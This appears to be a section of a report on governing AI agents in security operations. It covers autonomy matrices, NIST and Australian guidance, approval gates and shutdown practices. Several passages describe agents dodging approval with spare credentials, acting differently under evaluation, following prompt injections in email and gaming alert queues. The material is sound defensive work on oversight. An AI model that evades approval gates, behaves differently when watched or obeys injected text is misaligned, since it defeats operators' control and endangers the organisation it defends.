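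*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* describes a scheme that demotes an agent in a single category of incident when its failures in that category pass a threshold. The scheme also counts how often people override the agent, and promotes it only if its results stay good for a minimum period. Planted mistakes would help here too, to check that a low override count isn't due to inattentive reviewers.

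*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) goes further by treating every permission as provisional, to be justified by current evidence and operating conditions. The Security Autonomy Matrix does this more simply, with expiry dates and events that trigger a review.

The weak point is still how to decide when an agent has earned more autonomy. *The Agentic Company OS* leaves open how an agent's results should change its level, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, finds that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security work. A convincing trial would set the standard for promotion beforehand, count every containment action and every mistake, and compare the results with those of a SOC whose limits stayed the same.

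## The Security Autonomy Matrix: a limit for each kind of action

The Security Autonomy Matrix, which the security specialist Lenny Zeltser published in 2026, is a table in which security leaders write down what each AI system may do, how independently, and who answers for the result. Mohsin and colleagues tried to calculate how much autonomy a system should have, but the matrix has no formula. In a summary for SANS, Zeltser suggests starting with two or three rows that describe the authority a team's AI already has.

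Each row covers one workflow, such as removing phishing emails or isolating infected laptops. A workflow needs a row only if a mistake in it could do serious damage or be hard to reverse. The autonomy column gives a level for each kind of action in the workflow. The next column names an accountable person, who decides whether the AI system keeps, gains or loses autonomy. The gate is the point at which someone approves, overrides or undoes an action. The team uses the residual risk column to describe what harm could still happen despite the gate and which safeguard limits it. The last column lists the events that reopen the decision, called reevaluation triggers, and the date the row expires.

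### Five kinds of action

| Class | Examples | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Search logs or mailboxes | Nothing changes, but private data may leak |
| Write | Isolate a laptop, disable an account | Someone can reverse it, at a cost |
| Send | Email an employee or an outside researcher | Nobody can unsend a message |
| Spend | Use money or cloud quota | The budget may be gone before anyone looks |
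| Delete | Purge email, remove a firewall rule | The loss may be permanent |

The difficult boundary is between Write and Delete. An action is a Write if the AI system can undo every change in the same system, with the authority it already has and without a saved copy. Isolating a laptop is a Write because the AI system can reconnect it. Killing a process is a Delete because restarting the program doesn't bring back what was in its memory. Quarantining a file is also a Delete, since recovery depends on a stored copy that the security product will eventually erase.

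The team still has to consider an action's blast radius and whether anyone could undo it before the damage spreads, because the class doesn't determine how dangerous the action is. Killing a stuck web server's process is a Delete that may destroy nothing of value, while isolating a payment server is only a Write but could stop a company's sales.

### Five levels, several of them at once

| Level | Who takes the action | What people do |
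|---|---|---|
| L0, Manual | A person | All the work |
| L1, Advisory | A person | Decide whether to use the AI system's advice or draft |
| L2, Supervised | The AI system | Approve each action beforehand |
| L3, Conditional | The AI system, within set limits | Handle the exceptions |
| L4, Independent | The AI system | Audit its actions afterwards |

Authority increases most between L2 and L3, where the AI system first acts without needing approval for each action. L3 closely resembles the "action envelope" in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* because in both, a person sets the bounds in advance.

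One workflow can use several autonomy levels because its actions carry different risks. An agent that cleans up firewall rules might read them at L4, disable unused ones at L3 and delete them only at L2. A single level for the whole agent would either require people to approve every read or let the agent delete rules on its own. In *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, Huang similarly objects that a framework from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, doesn't clearly distinguish an agent that can write with approval from one that works fully autonomously but can only read.

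Some commands combine more than one class of action. If one command quarantines a message and emails its sender, the lower of the Delete and Send levels applies. A script can do almost anything, so if the team can't predict its effects, a person has to inspect and approve each run.

### A complete row for a phishing agent

Zeltser's main example is an agent that removes phishing messages from employees' mailboxes. The table shows the agent's row of the matrix twice, first for permanent deletion and then for recoverable quarantine. The numbers and most of the details are invented.

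| Column | With permanent deletion | With quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Remove phishing messages after an employee reports one | Same |
| Autonomy | Read L4 (messages matching the report); Write L4 (updates the ticket); Send L1 (drafts notices to staff); Delete L2 (purges messages) | Read, Write and Send unchanged; Delete L3 (quarantines up to 50 copies per report) |
| Accountable person | SOC manager, by name | Same |
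| Gate | An analyst approves each deletion and audits searches and ticket changes monthly | An analyst approves larger batches and any permanent deletion, and keeps up the monthly audit; an administrator can restore messages |
| Residual risk and safeguard | An analyst may approve a wrong deletion, so the request includes the original message | A legitimate message may go missing unnoticed, so the quarantine keeps messages for 30 days and an analyst checks a weekly sample |
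| Triggers and expiry | A new model reopens the row; a clean quarter and a working quarantine are grounds for L3; expires after a year | Two legitimate messages removed in a quarter, or a new model; expires after six months |

Removing a message still counts as a Delete even with the quarantine. If adding a safeguard changed the class, the team could forget that the action becomes permanent when someone misconfigures the quarantine or the 30 days run out. The quarantine makes a mistake less harmful, so the level can rise.

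Suppose the agent removes 1,000 messages in a quarter and ten of them are legitimate. If analysts had to approve each permanent deletion and caught 46% of the mistakes, as Bono's did with wrong "malicious" verdicts, the agent would destroy an average of 5.4 legitimate messages. With quarantine at L3, which needs no approval, all ten would leave the inbox, but the company would lose fewer if it recovered at least five. Requiring approval for quarantine would reduce losses further, so the case for L3 depends on the drawbacks of approval, such as delay. If analysts took 23 minutes to pick up each request, the median in Kohgadai's survey, the 990 real phishing messages would spend a combined 380 hours longer in employees' inboxes.

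However, recovery depends on someone noticing the mistake. An employee who never saw a customer's email can't ask for it back, and a message restored after three weeks may come too late to save an order. The weekly sample is therefore as important as the quarantine.

Microsoft offers a similar choice in one of its email security products. By default, people approve the removals that its automated investigations recommend. According to Microsoft's *Automated remediation in Automated investigation and response (AIR)*, an administrator can instead allow automatic removal of groups of messages that share a malicious file or link. The only automatic action is "soft delete", which leaves messages recoverable for as long as the mailbox's retention settings allow. Groups of more than 10,000 messages still need approval. That cap is much looser than the 50 in the example. If the product wrongly judged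 a widely shared link to be malicious, it could remove messages containing that link from every inbox in a medium-sized company.

### When the agent reads what outsiders write

A phishing agent has to read email from strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection. For workflows like this, Zeltser's rule is to keep every class of action at L2 or below if its mistakes would be serious or hard to reverse. If the team needs a higher level, it should tighten the limits on what the agent can reach or change.

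Permanent deletion clearly falls under the rule, but quarantine arguably doesn't if the cap is low. A hidden instruction might still cause the agent to quarantine a supplier's invoices, but the agent would need approval to go beyond 50 copies. The cap in the example applies to each report, though, so an attacker who could trigger many reports could do more damage. A daily cap across all reports would limit that damage.

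Reading needs a limit too, because an agent at L4 could follow an injected instruction to search the finance director's mailbox, and nobody would see the search until the next audit. The row therefore restricts the agent to messages that match the report.

### Raising, lowering and renewing a level

To raise an action's autonomy level, a team needs a documented track record, explicit limits, a business reason and the accountable person's approval. In one of Zeltser's examples, an agent is first allowed to isolate machines at L2. Three months of accurate isolations would justify raising isolation to L3, but only for high-confidence detections and at most five workstations per incident. Isolating a sixth workstation, or any server, would still need approval.

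A quarter without mistakes is stronger evidence when the agent has handled more cases. After 125 isolations without a mistake, the true error rate could still be 2.4%, and after ten it could be as high as 26%. A team could therefore require a minimum number of cases as well as a minimum period.

Triggers that count mistakes have the same problem. The agent that wrongly removed ten messages out of 1,000 was right 99% of the time, which would satisfy the leaders Slankamenac had in mind, yet it made five times as many mistakes as the limit of two. An agent that was wrong 5% of the time but removed 20 messages per period would reach two mistakes in only about a quarter of periods. A count makes sense if the aim is to limit total harm, but a team that wants to know whether the agent has become less accurate needs an error rate. Both measures include only the mistakes that somebody finds.

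AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* scores an agent on its last 50 actions rather than over a set period of time. The agent must also meet a separate minimum for safety, so high scores elsewhere can't make up for unsafe behavior, as they could in Mohsin and colleagues' formula. But 50 actions is a short record for judging high-stakes actions, and AWS assigns one tier to the whole agent, whereas the matrix sets a limit for each kind of action. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* also promotes the agent as a whole, through stages from "Intern" to "Principal".

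The AWS design also demotes an agent immediately if its safety score falls too low or software detects prompt injection. In the matrix, a trigger only starts a review, in which a person decides whether to lower the level. That could take days, so a team also needs someone with the authority to stop the agent at once.

When the expiry date passes, every level above L2 falls to L2, even if nobody has noticed a problem, and stays there until the accountable person renews the row based on the agent's recent record. Even searches the agent used to run alone then need approval. Zeltser intends the annoyance to push the accountable person to decide.

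Falling back to approval can be the riskier option. In the earlier ransomware example, waiting to isolate the laptop did far more harm than it prevented. If a row for laptop isolation expired on a Friday night, the delay would do that harm in every real attack over the weekend, and probably much more with nobody at work. A team can reduce the danger by setting expiry dates for weekday mornings and sending warnings weeks ahead. For urgent actions, it could also fall back to a tighter L3 limit, such as one laptop per incident, although that departs from Zeltser's rule.

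### Turning the row into permissions

The team has to translate each level into settings it can enforce, because a row in a document can't stop an agent. This can be awkward for email, where Google and Microsoft divide permissions differently. According to Google, Gmail's "modify" permission lets an app read and send mail but not permanently delete it. Microsoft's *Remove-MgBetaUserMessagePermanent* documents a command that permanently deletes a message and needs only the permission to read and write mail. *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared*, a version of that permission that also covers shared mailboxes, excludes sending.

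Neither Google's nor Microsoft's permission is enough by itself to enforce the limits in the phishing row. On Gmail, the agent could send the notices it is only supposed to draft. The agent couldn't send anything on Microsoft's system, but it could purge messages without asking.

A team can solve this by putting a separate program between the agent and the mailboxes. The program holds the mail permission and offers the agent only a search, a quarantine command and a way to request permanent deletion. It counts the copies in each batch and sends the request to an analyst if there are more than 50. The agent has no credential that would let it skip this check.

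AWS similarly puts its controls in a gateway outside the agent, which compares every tool call with written policies. A policy that forbids a call overrides any that permit it. The gateway also hides forbidden tools from the agent. An operator can block everything with a single policy, which AWS says usually takes effect within seconds. AWS sells the software involved and gives no results from customers.

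An agent that works in several workflows with different limits needs a separate account for each, because an account with all the permissions combined would let it use the broadest ones in every workflow. It also mustn't get around a limit by asking another agent for help. If the phishing agent can only draft messages, it shouldn't be able to pass its draft to an agent that can send them.

Separate accounts also make the logs more useful, because analysts can tell the agent's actions from a colleague's. For each action, the log should record what the agent read or changed, the result and who approved it. The team can set an alarm for any action outside the row's limits and use the same log to count mistakes towards the triggers. The team should also test the controls, for example by having the agent try to quarantine 51 copies of a harmless message.

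Sometimes no setting matches the level in the row. Defender, for example, has no approval option for a payment server. If a manual check can't make up for the missing setting, Zeltser advises lowering the level to one the team can enforce. Here the team would switch off automatic containment for the server and record L1, and an analyst would isolate it by hand.

### What still rests on judgement

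The matrix lists the decisions a team needs to make but gives little help in making them well. It doesn't define what counts as a large blast radius or a fast enough reversal. One careful manager could assign a phishing agent L2 and another could assign the same agent L3, and both could justify their choice in the table. Writing the reasons down at least lets somebody challenge them later, which is difficult when the limits exist only in the settings of several products.

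More seriously, the matrix omits the harm an attacker could do while a request waits for approval. The gate depends on how much harm a wrong action could do and how quickly someone could undo it. A team that followed the columns literally would probably put every server at L2, including the payment server under the fast attack, where acting at once had the lower expected harm. The team could correct this by adding the expected harm from a late response to the residual risk column, along with the name of someone who can approve requests at night.

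There appears to be no independent account of a team using the matrix, let alone a comparison of mistakes or response times with and without it. The values in Zeltser's sample rows are invented. The method is new, and few organisations can test it yet. Salivio (2026), in *CISOs cautious as agentic AI adoption in security lags*, reports that only 6% of 650 security chiefs surveyed by the software company Splunk had fully deployed agentic AI in security operations.

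Researchers could test the matrix without deploying an agent by giving 20 security managers the same description of a workflow and asking each to fill in a row. If the managers chose widely different levels, the entries would mostly reflect personal preference, and teams would need firmer rules for choosing a level before they relied on the matrix.

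## The US draft Cyber AI Profile

A team that wants firmer rules for choosing autonomy levels might turn to government guidance. The US standards institute NIST publishes the Cybersecurity Framework, which organisations can use voluntarily to manage security risks. Version 2.0 sets out 106 outcomes under six functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover). Each outcome is called a "subcategory" and has its own code, such as RS.MI-01 for containing incidents, under Respond. The organisation decides how to achieve each outcome.

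NIST also publishes profiles, which apply the framework to a particular setting and rank the outcomes by priority. The draft by Megas and colleagues (IR 8596) does this for AI in three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI for defence, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. A SOC agent falls under Defend because it is used for defence, and under Secure because an intruder who takes it over gains whatever access it has.

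Most of the advice on autonomy is in Defend. Megas and colleagues give each outcome a proposed priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational), usually with notes on what AI could do and what could go wrong. They call the ranking subjective, invite organisations to change it and say that "foundational" doesn't mean low priority. They leave "AI" undefined, so the same notes apply to both a simple anomaly detector and an agent that plans its own steps.

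### Who sets the limit

| Subcategory | Priority | Recommendation under Defend |
|---|---|---|
| GV.OC-02 | 2 | Learn what AI can and can't do, to balance automation with human oversight |
| GV.RM-02 | 2 | Add AI to the formal statement of how much risk the organisation accepts |
| GV.RR-01 | 1 | Name the leaders who approve and oversee AI-driven defence |
| GV.RR-02 | 1 | Assign responsibility for actions such as automated blocking |
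| GV.PO-01 | 1 | Write rules for AI-driven actions, including when people review them |
| ID.RA-04 | 1 | Include overreliance and "excessive agency" in risk assessments |
| ID.RA-05 | 2 | Check that a tool is mature enough for its purpose before deploying it |

Excessive agency means that a system can do more than its job requires, like the agent with an administrator's credentials described earlier.

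The draft Cyber AI Profile (Megas et al.) puts responsibility and policy first, which makes sense because someone has to decide how many mistakes are tolerable before anyone can set a threshold. But it gives no rule for choosing an autonomy level based on the risk assessment. A team could record that wrongly isolating its payment server would cost $2 million and still not know whether the agent should ask for approval before doing it.

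### Approval and confidence

| Subcategory | Priority | Recommendation under Defend |
|---|---|---|
| GV.OC-05 | 2 | Use human checks and confidence thresholds to judge whether an output is reliable enough to act on |
| PR.IR-01 | 2 | Put human approval or a policy check in front of network changes and the use of privileges |
| DE.AE-02 | 2 | Supplement AI-driven actions with human review when analysing suspicious events |
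| DE.AE-04 | 1 | Have people check the AI system's estimate of an attack's scope against reliable data |
| DE.AE-06 | 2 | Share findings with their context and confidence scores |
| RS.MA-02 | 1 | Include human review in incident handling, so that responders take appropriate actions |
| RS.MA-04 | 2 | Pass an incident to an analyst if the AI system misclassifies it or exaggerates its impact |
| RS.CO-02 | 3 | Decide which incident notices the system may send alone |

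Megas and colleagues don't suggest a value for the confidence threshold, and in the Defend notes they don't tell teams to check that the scores are calibrated. Without that check, a threshold can be useless. For example, every output from Canale's small models would have passed a threshold of 0.85, because their confidence scores were always 0.9.

The "or" in PR.IR-01 gives teams a lot of freedom. A company could satisfy the recommendation either by requiring an analyst to approve every firewall change or by letting software approve any change that matches a written policy.

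The timing of human review is also unclear. RS.MA-02 could mean that an analyst approves each action beforehand or checks it the next morning. GV.PO-01 calls for review "before risk decisions are made". If a risk decision is the choice to isolate one laptop, a human would have to review every action. But if it is the choice to let an agent isolate laptops in general, the agent could act alone within a policy that people have approved.

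Elsewhere, Megas and colleagues support both approaches. In their notes on containment under Defend (RS.MI-01, priority 3), AI recommends steps so that the team can move faster. But their general description of Defend includes automated lockdown, and under Thwart they recommend automatically blocking or isolating systems (RS.MA-04, priority 2).

The draft profile distinguishes autonomous from reviewed actions most clearly for incident notices. Under RS.CO-02, a team sets criteria for when the system may send a notice on its own, and Megas and colleagues suggest that a notice with legal implications may need human review. A team could write similar criteria for isolating machines, where a mistake may do more immediate harm.

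### Measuring mistakes and withdrawing autonomy

| Subcategory | Priority | Recommendation under Defend |
|---|---|---|
| GV.OV-01 | 2 | Check whether AI reduces false positives without missing more attacks |
| GV.OV-03 | 2 | Measure precision, recall and how often people override the system |
| ID.IM-03 | 3 | Investigate frequent overrides and signs that the model's behaviour is drifting |
| ID.RA-06 | 2 | Define the conditions for disabling AI autonomy |
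| ID.IM-04, RS.MI-01 | 3 | Include disabling an agent's autonomy in response plans and containment procedures |
| RS.MA-05 | 2 | Define triggers for rolling back an AI component |
| RC.RP-01 | 2 | Check that AI defences are reliable again after an incident |
| RC.RP-04 | 2 | Review how accurately they performed during it |
| RC.RP-05 | 3 | Test restored AI defences before declaring normal operation |
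| RC.CO-03 | 3 | Tell those affected when to expect automated defences back |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the system detects. Some teams combine it with precision into a single number, the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here *P* is precision and *R* is recall. Megas and colleagues warn that this score can be misleading if false positives are much worse than missed attacks. For example, a system with 99% precision and 70% recall scores 0.82, as does one with 70% precision and 99% recall. If each system isolated 100 laptops, the first would isolate about one by mistake and the second about 30.

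Override rates are harder to interpret. A low rate could mean that the verdicts are good or that analysts are not paying attention, and a team would again need to plant mistakes to tell which.

Learning from feedback can also create a weakness. Megas and colleagues describe an attacker who repeatedly sets off a detector that learns from daily activity, without disrupting the network (GV.SC-01, priority 2). The detector gradually learns to treat the attacker's activity as a false alarm and stops raising alerts. They suggest turning off this learning or validating the data before the detector learns from it. An agent that becomes more cautious whenever analysts reverse its actions could have the same weakness.

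The organisation again decides the conditions for disabling autonomy. These conditions deserve a higher priority than 2 wherever an agent already acts alone, because a team working strictly in order of priority could have an owner and a policy for months before agreeing when to stop the agent. The team also has to cover the agent's work while its autonomy is disabled. If the agent normally isolates laptops at night, somebody needs to be on call until its autonomy is restored.

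### A limit for blocking internet addresses

Suppose a SOC wants an agent to block outside IP addresses at the company's firewall, and an analyst can remove a block in seconds. Several websites may share one address, so a wrong block could still cut staff off from a supplier.

First, the security chief approves the policy, and the SOC manager is accountable for the blocks (GV.RR-01 and GV.RR-02). The company's leaders accept an average of one wrong block a month (GV.RM-02). In its risk assessment, the team finds that the agent's firewall account could change any rule, so it replaces the account with one that can only add addresses to a block list (ID.RA-04).

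Next comes the confidence threshold (GV.OC-05). For a year, the agent proposes blocks without carrying them out, and analysts investigate all 1,000 proposals.

| Agent's confidence score | Proposed blocks | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or higher | 600 | 3 |
| From 0.95 up to 0.99 | 250 | 10 |
| Below 0.95 | 150 | 45 |

If the agent could act alone at 0.95, it would make 13 wrong blocks a year, just over the 12 that the leaders accept. At 0.99 it would make three, so the team chooses 0.99. The other 400 proposals, about eight a week, would go to an analyst.

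Of those 400, 55 are wrong. If analysts caught 46% of the wrong ones, as they did with wrong "malicious" verdicts in Bono's experiment, they would approve about 30 wrong blocks a year, ten times as many as the agent would make alone. The total number of wrong blocks would far exceed the leaders' limit, even though a person had approved most of them.

The team could instead reject every proposal below 0.95. The analysts would then approve about five wrong blocks a year, bringing the total to about eight. But the company would lose 105 correct blocks, and the attackers behind them might get in. Leaders who worried more about break-ins than about interrupted suppliers could reasonably accept 33 wrong blocks a year instead, and either choice is compatible with the draft.

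Suppose the team rejects the low scores. Its limit might read as follows:

- **Alone:** The agent may block an address if its score is at least 0.99 and the address isn't on a list of important suppliers and customers. A separate program checks both conditions (PR.IR-01).
- **With approval:** An analyst decides on scores from 0.95 up to 0.99, and on any listed address that scores at least 0.95.
- **Never:** The agent may not remove blocks or change other firewall rules.
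- **Withdrawal:** The agent needs approval for every block after three wrong ones in a month, after a change of model or if the team suspects tampering (ID.RA-06).
- **Return:** The agent must pass a test on past cases, and the SOC manager must agree, before it acts alone again (RC.RP-05).

The SOC manager reviews the agent's precision, recall and override rate every month (GV.OV-03).

The draft omits two important considerations. The guidance under Defend doesn't separate actions that a team can easily undo from those it can't, so the recommendations don't account for how easily a block can be removed. Megas and colleagues also don't tell the team to estimate the harm an attacker could do while a proposal waits for approval. If that harm were large, the team might let the agent block an address for ten minutes while an analyst decides.

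### The profile's status

IR 8596 is an "initial preliminary draft", and Megas and colleagues warn that it may change significantly. Public comments closed on 30 January 2026. NIST then held three online working sessions in April and May on the profile's contents, further technical material and usability. In November 2026, NIST's project page listed the profile's status as "Reviewing Comments". The next formal stage is an initial public draft.

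"SI" stands for "super intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order directed US executive agencies to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and in documents not governed by statute. NIST now uses "SI" for the same broad range of technology, so the change doesn't narrow the profile to more powerful systems. The draft still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title.

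For now, the profile works best as a checklist of decisions to make. NIST is also developing more detailed security controls for AI, including separate sets for single agents and groups of agents. These may give a SOC more help with permissions, but each organisation may still have to decide which actions need approval.

### Practices for agents that exceed their instructions

On 16 October 2026, NIST published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on incidents that AI agents cause during training and evaluation. According to the National Law Review, the practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, but organisations that deploy agents can use them too. For a SOC, the Australian-led guidance that CISA and NSA co-signed is more directly relevant.

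The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. These controls include any policy or security measure that sets the scope of the task or ensures human oversight. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which the organisation's system is the target, a control incident originates in the AI system. A "near-miss" is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

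"Uninstructed" has a narrow meaning here. The agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker directed it. Applied to a SOC agent, the definitions would probably work like this:

| Event | Classification |
|---|---|
| The agent isolates a healthy laptop within its limit | Neither; it made a mistake but broke no control |
| Text in an email tricks the agent into disabling an account | Not a control incident in itself, because the attacker gave the instruction |
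| The agent finds another credential and uses it to avoid an approval step | Control incident, if the action is significant |
| The agent tries to do this but a gateway stops it | Near-miss |

A SOC should therefore stop an agent that is following an attacker's instructions as quickly as it would stop one in a control incident.

Several of the practices would suit deployed agents. The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access it needs and sending its network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved destinations. They expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes frequently, so a team shouldn't rely on an agent overlooking a spare credential.

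The draft Cyber AI Profile also recommends keeping agents away from the logs used to monitor them. This is awkward in a SOC, where reading logs is much of the agent's job. The team could let the agent search the company's security logs but store the record of its own actions somewhere it can't access.

The shutdown practices call for automatically stopping the affected agent, pausing similar ones and revoking any credentials it accessed. In a SOC, pausing every copy of a triage agent during an attack could leave thousands of alerts unread, and an attacker might trigger the shutdown to cause this. The shutdown plan should therefore specify who or what takes over, such as on-call analysts and a few fixed playbooks for clear cases of ransomware.

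Before restarting an agent, the team would rebuild it from trusted versions of its software and settings, and test the monitoring, logging, network restrictions, permissions and shutdown mechanism. The agencies suggest replaying the incident to confirm that the stronger controls would have caught it. They also suggest then recording the decision to restart and the remaining risk. A SOC could add these replays to the tests it runs after each model update.

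Other practices, such as preserving the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and intermediate training checkpoints, are mostly for developers. A SOC that rents its model from a vendor usually has neither, so it would need a contract requiring the vendor to preserve this evidence and cooperate in an investigation. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review recommend reviewing vendor contracts now. They expect courts and others to use these practices to judge whether a company acted reasonably, even though they are voluntary.

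## Australian and allied guidance: approval for high-impact actions

Two documents from May 2026 are more definite than the US draft about when an AI system needs a person's approval. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence agency that includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, led the work on both. It worked with two US agencies and one each from the UK, Canada and New Zealand to write *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which covers agents of every kind. CISA (2026), one of the US agencies, announced the document on 1 May.

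*Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* is guidance for security teams. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published it alone on 27 May, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre reissued it on 12 August with its Canadian, New Zealand and UK counterparts as co-authors. No US agency co-authored it.

### Five kinds of risk

In *Careful adoption*, the six agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories and give a scenario for each. The last column of the table applies the same risks to a SOC.

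| Risk | The agencies' scenario | A SOC equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a procurement agent through a minor tool and approves payments | An attacker takes over a triage agent that can also disable accounts |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permissions that nobody has rechecked since it started | An agent can still isolate a server that the team exempted last week |
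| Behaviour | An update agent deletes firewall logs because an insider added this to a routine request | An agent told to shorten the alert queue closes alerts without investigating them |
| Structural | Agents hand a vague task back and forth, then accept one another's false outputs | One agent invents a suspicious address and another blocks it |
| Accountability | Several agents process a payment wrongly and nobody can tell which one caused the error | After a wrong isolation, the logs don't show which agent chose the target |

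The categories overlap. The agencies classify the update agent under behaviour, but it could delete the logs only because it had write access across the file system. A clearer instruction might have helped, but narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion whatever the insider wrote.

The agencies also warn that an agent may behave differently when it is being evaluated. That weakens the case for giving an agent more autonomy based on its test results, because one that isolates machines correctly in exercises may be less careful on the live network. Evidence from real incidents is better but takes longer to collect.

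### Low-risk tasks only

The strictest advice is in the introduction, where the agencies tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out most SOC agents, since even a read-only agent may search employees' mail and security logs, which are both sensitive.

But later in the document, the agencies explain how to control agents that take high-stakes actions, which would be pointless if agents should never take them. They also recommend starting with low-risk tasks, increasing access and autonomy in phases, and using controls that stop an agent from moving itself into riskier work. The guidance more plausibly means that organisations should begin with low-risk tasks and that people should decide whether an agent moves on to riskier ones. An organisation that followed the introduction literally would have to keep agents out of its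 SOC for now.

CISA's announcement sums up one recommendation as limiting an agent's autonomy by not giving it broad access. Strictly speaking, that limits its authority.

### When a person has to approve

The agencies want a person to approve every high-impact action beforehand. The system's designers or operators decide which actions count as high-impact, so an agent can't decide that a request is too minor to need approval. To identify high-impact actions, an organisation classifies each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

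The agencies give three examples of actions that need human approval because mistakes could do serious damage: resetting a system, deleting critical records and "network egress" (sending traffic out of the network). Requests to delete logs should also wait for a person's approval.

Egress is an awkward example for a SOC because an agent sends traffic out each time it checks a suspicious address against an external database. Having a person approve every lookup would use up much of the time the agent saves. A team could instead approve in advance a short list of destinations and the kinds of data the agent may send to them, and require approval for anything else.

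For high-impact actions, the agencies recommend just-in-time credentials, which prevent an agent from acting without approval. For example, an agent might normally be unable to disable accounts. When an analyst approves a request to disable one, a separate service could issue a credential that works only for that account and expires after a few minutes.

The advice on uncertainty, that an unsure agent should by default stop and pass the problem to a person, fits security work less well. Stopping is sensible for an agent that pays invoices, since a late payment usually does little harm. But if an agent stops halfway through a ransomware investigation at 3 a.m., the attack continues. A SOC therefore has to decide what failing safely means for each action. For example, an unsure agent might end the suspicious login session while it asks the on-call analyst whether to isolate the machine.

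### Agreement between agents

The agencies recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and a person's approval as well for high-stakes actions. A SOC manager could easily miss this advice because it appears under third-party components, in a section mainly for developers and vendors.

The benefit depends on whether the agents make different mistakes. Suppose one agent proposes *W* wrong actions and a second agent checks them. A share *s* of the mistakes comes from a weakness that both agents have, so the second agent approves all of these. It catches a share *c* of the rest. The number of wrong actions that get through is

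$$W\,[\,s + (1-s)(1-c)\,]$$

Suppose one agent proposes 1,000 isolations, 50 of them wrong, and a second agent checks them, catching 80% of the mistakes that don't come from a weakness both agents share. If they share no weakness, 10 wrong isolations get through. If half the mistakes come from a shared weakness, 30 get through, and adding a third agent with the same weakness reduces that only to 26. A team would gain more by choosing a checker that uses a different model and different evidence than by adding copies of the first agent.

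A checker also rejects some correct actions. If it wrongly rejected 5% of the 950 correct isolations, about 48 real attacks would continue. The team could send rejected isolations to an analyst instead of cancelling them. With no shared weakness, the analyst would receive about 88 requests, far fewer than 1,000.

An analyst who sees that three agents support an action may check it less carefully, so it might help to hide the vote until the analyst has looked at the evidence. The agencies also warn that a compromised agent can exploit a consensus mechanism, for instance by feeding the others false information.

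### The rule for security teams

The May edition of *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* is more direct. In it, ASD tells organisations to use "human-in-the-loop approval for high impact or state-changing actions", and next recommends limiting autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible".

ASD justifies the rule by citing hallucinated outputs and attackers who manipulate AI systems. It also lists overreliance and "oversight fatigue" as risks, so it recognises that approval can fail, as it often did in Bono's experiment. But it doesn't define "high impact" or set a maximum scope for autonomous actions.

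The document follows the six functions of Australia's Information Security Manual, which match those in the US framework. Three of them cover handling an attack.

| Function | What AI may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Find unusual behaviour and rank alerts | Validate the findings |
| Respond | Explain the incident, put response steps in order and run several playbooks at once | Oversee high-impact decisions, review containment in uncertain cases and check incident updates |
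| Recover | Plan and trigger recovery, and compare restored systems with known baselines | Approve destructive or irreversible changes |

AI used for detection can cause harm without changing any production system, because a suppressed alert can hide an intruder. In ASD's example of a SOC platform, the organisation gradually gains confidence in the platform's ability to suppress false positives. Suppressing one alert is arguably neither high impact nor state-changing, so a team could follow the rule and still let the platform suppress alerts unchecked. The team could close this gap by checking a weekly sample of suppressed alerts and requiring approval to suppress any that involve administrators' accounts.

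During incident response, the order of steps matters, and ASD expects AI to coordinate them across accounts, machines and networks. If a team resets a stolen password but leaves the intruder's session open, the intruder may stay logged in. ASD is stricter than the US draft about incident updates. It lets AI draft them but requires a responder to check them before they go out, whereas the US draft lets a team set criteria for sending some notices automatically.

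During recovery, AI may also work out a sequence of steps for an incident that no playbook covers. Because nobody could have preapproved the whole sequence, the rule would require a person to approve it unless every step that changes a system was already on an approved list. Even approved steps could do harm in an unfamiliar order. ASD also recommends checking the integrity of AI models before turning autonomous functions back on. A person or a separate tool should do this, because an attacker may have altered the AI system and made its own checks unreliable.

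### Isolating a laptop

Suppose an AI system detects ransomware on a salesperson's laptop. Isolating the laptop changes its state, so the first half of ASD's rule requires approval. But isolation affects only one machine, the SOC manager can authorise it in advance, and an analyst can reconnect the laptop in moments. Isolation therefore also meets all three conditions that the second half sets for autonomous action.

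A sensible way to resolve the conflict is to treat narrow, preapproved and reversible actions as an exception to the general requirement for approval. If that requirement took priority instead, the system could take only actions that change nothing, such as searching logs. The word "reversible" would then have no purpose, since nobody needs to reverse a search.

Other parts of the document support this reading. ASD lets AI run response playbooks, which usually involve state changes, and during recovery it asks for approval only for destructive or irreversible changes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also recommends technical guardrails against "high impact or irreversible actions" taken without appropriate control, and does not mention state changes in general.

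*Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, later advice from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), recommends automated responses that meet the same three conditions and doesn't repeat the approval requirement. It covers internet-facing services, so it doesn't settle the question for laptops, but it does show that ASD accepts some automatic changes.

The rule could then allow an AI system to make a change without approval only if the change is narrow, preapproved, reversible and low in impact. The low-impact condition is necessary because a narrow, reversible change can still cause serious disruption.

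| Action | Narrow | Reversible | Low impact | Without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a salesperson's laptop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if preapproved |
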